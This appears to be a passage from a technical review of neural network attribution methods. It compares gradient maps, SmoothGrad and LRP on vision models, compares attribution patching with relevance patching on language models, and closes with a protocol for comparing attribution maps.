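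Gradient maps did somewhat better than chance on position. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, between 25% and 30% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the outlines, which covered 18% of the image on average. On sign, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP all scored between 0.495 and 0.504, where random scores would get 0.5, so positive and negative attribution were spread over the image in almost the same way. A map can be concentrated in the right region and still score 0.5 on sign if the signs within that region are random.

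In the same experiment, the gradient was no worse at locating the object in ResNet-101 than in the shallower ResNet-18. The share of top pixels inside the outline was 0.283 for ResNet-18 and 0.286 for ResNet-101 on the X-rays, and 0.337 and 0.345 on photographs of pets. This share should have fallen with depth if shattering noise spoiled the maps of deep networks, so the result is some evidence against that, although skip connections may have prevented the shattering in these networks.

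### Direct interventions in language models

In a language model, researchers can replace the activations of one component and measure how the output changes. This is activation patching. It provides a kind of known answer for the component's effect, though only for that particular replacement. It also needs a separate run of the model for every component, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient. If $n$ is the component's activation for the original prompt, $n'$ its activation for a changed prompt, and $L$ the measured output, the estimate is

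$$(n'-n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

This method, attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient in this formula with a coefficient from LRP and called the result relevance patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a modified backward pass.

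They tested both estimates on sentences such as "After Ben and Anna went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". In the changed prompt, the two names swapped roles. They correlated each estimate with the effects measured by activation patching, for 100 prompt pairs and eight models. The table gives the results for four of the models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

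| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

(The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. MLPs are the fully connected layers between the attention layers.)

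Relevance patching was more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, often by a wide margin. It was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on the others.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the weakness of attribution patching partly to noisy gradients, citing the work on shattering, but their own settings suggest another cause. For linear layers, they used the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to Gradient × Input, rather than any of the LRP rules that reduce noise. Relevance patching differs from the gradient in how it treats normalisation layers, activation functions and, in some models, the gates that multiply two signals.

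Patching usually makes large changes, so the gradient can be wrong simply because the function is curved, even without noise. For example, at an input of 1, the activation function GELU has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08. If a replacement lowers the input from 1 to 0, the output falls by 0.84. Relevance patching predicts this exactly because it uses the output divided by the input, which is 0.84, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.08. The gradient is better for a small change. If the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the output falls by 0.107, and the gradient predicts 0.108 while relevance patching predicts 0.084.

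Earlier work also points to curvature. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of direct interventions. The researchers examined the largest outlier by moving gradually from the original activation to its replacement. The output followed a smooth curve, whereas shattering would have made the slope jump about. Because the curve flattened out, extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

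Depth does not explain the pattern either. For MLP outputs, the correlation for attribution patching rose from 0.195 in GPT-2 Small to 0.551 in the deeper GPT-2 Medium, then fell to 0.006 in GPT-2 Large, the deepest of the three. A simple test for noise would be to average the gradient over slightly perturbed activations. This should improve the estimates if noise is the problem, but errors from curvature over a large change would mostly remain.

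Gradient estimates can also be accurate in one model and misleading in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested them in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated at 0.946 with the results of direct interventions. In π0.5, direct intervention showed that changing the direction in an instruction had a negative effect, but the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of all the changes tested. Researchers should check a sample of components directly before relying on gradient estimates for a new model.

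### How the methods compare in 2026

Recent comparisons favour LRP over the plain gradient, with SmoothGrad in between. *Playing the Network Backward* tested a range of methods on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using 565 ImageNet photographs. Pixel flipping is similar to the deletion test. Lower values are better for both pixel flipping and maximum sensitivity.

| Method | Attribution inside the object | Pixel flipping, first 20% of steps | Maximum sensitivity |
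|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP adds rules for attention layers. SmoothGrad closed 45% of the gap between the plain gradient and AttnLRP in localisation and 64% in pixel flipping. Noise therefore probably explains a good part of the gradient's disadvantage, though SmoothGrad also describes a blurred version of the model. The researchers tuned SmoothGrad and the LRP methods for localisation on separate images, while the plain gradient has no settings to tune. Each LRP method took about 0.1 seconds per image, and SmoothGrad took 1.1 seconds.

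Good localisation did not guarantee faithfulness. The paper's own method placed more attribution inside the object than any other method (0.711), but its pixel-flipping score of 7.48 was worse than SmoothGrad's. LRP rules had the best pixel-flipping scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The best on VGG-16 was LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the basic rule to prevent division by values near zero. Its maps kept a rank correlation of 0.34 after full randomisation, so the faithfulness and randomisation tests again gave conflicting results.

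The advantage of LRP was smaller in a test on language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 wrong answers and altered the highest-scoring parts of each prompt to see whether this corrected the error. Two LRP methods succeeded in every case, after altering 1.7 and 2.0 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The gradient succeeded in 96.7% of cases and needed 3.7 tokens. It usually found the relevant part of the prompt but ranked more irrelevant tokens above it than the LRP methods did.

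### A protocol for comparing maps

The following steps keep the effects of noise apart from other differences between maps.

1. **Keep the signs.** State which output the maps explain, which baseline and LRP rule each method uses, and how the software combines colour channels. Report results for absolute scores separately.
2. **State the normalisation.** Divide every map by its root mean square and report its mean on that scale. For SSIM, also report the window size and the constants, and use the same ones throughout.
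3. **Add two controls.** Put a map of random numbers and the output of an edge detector through every comparison. The random map gives the score for a method with no information, and the edge detector gives the score for one that uses only the image.
4. **Estimate the noise for each method and each model.** Correlate maps from two noisy copies of the same image, at several noise levels. Check that the class score stays roughly the same.
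5. **Compare the maps before and after smoothing.** Average about 50 noisy copies and report both scores. If two methods use the same gradient, also compare one method's map of one copy with the other method's map of another copy. For training runs, compare the similarity between runs with the repeatability of each run's own maps.
6. **Test faithfulness separately.** Use the trained model and the maps that people will actually see, and include both controls. Do not combine the result with the similarity scores into a single number.
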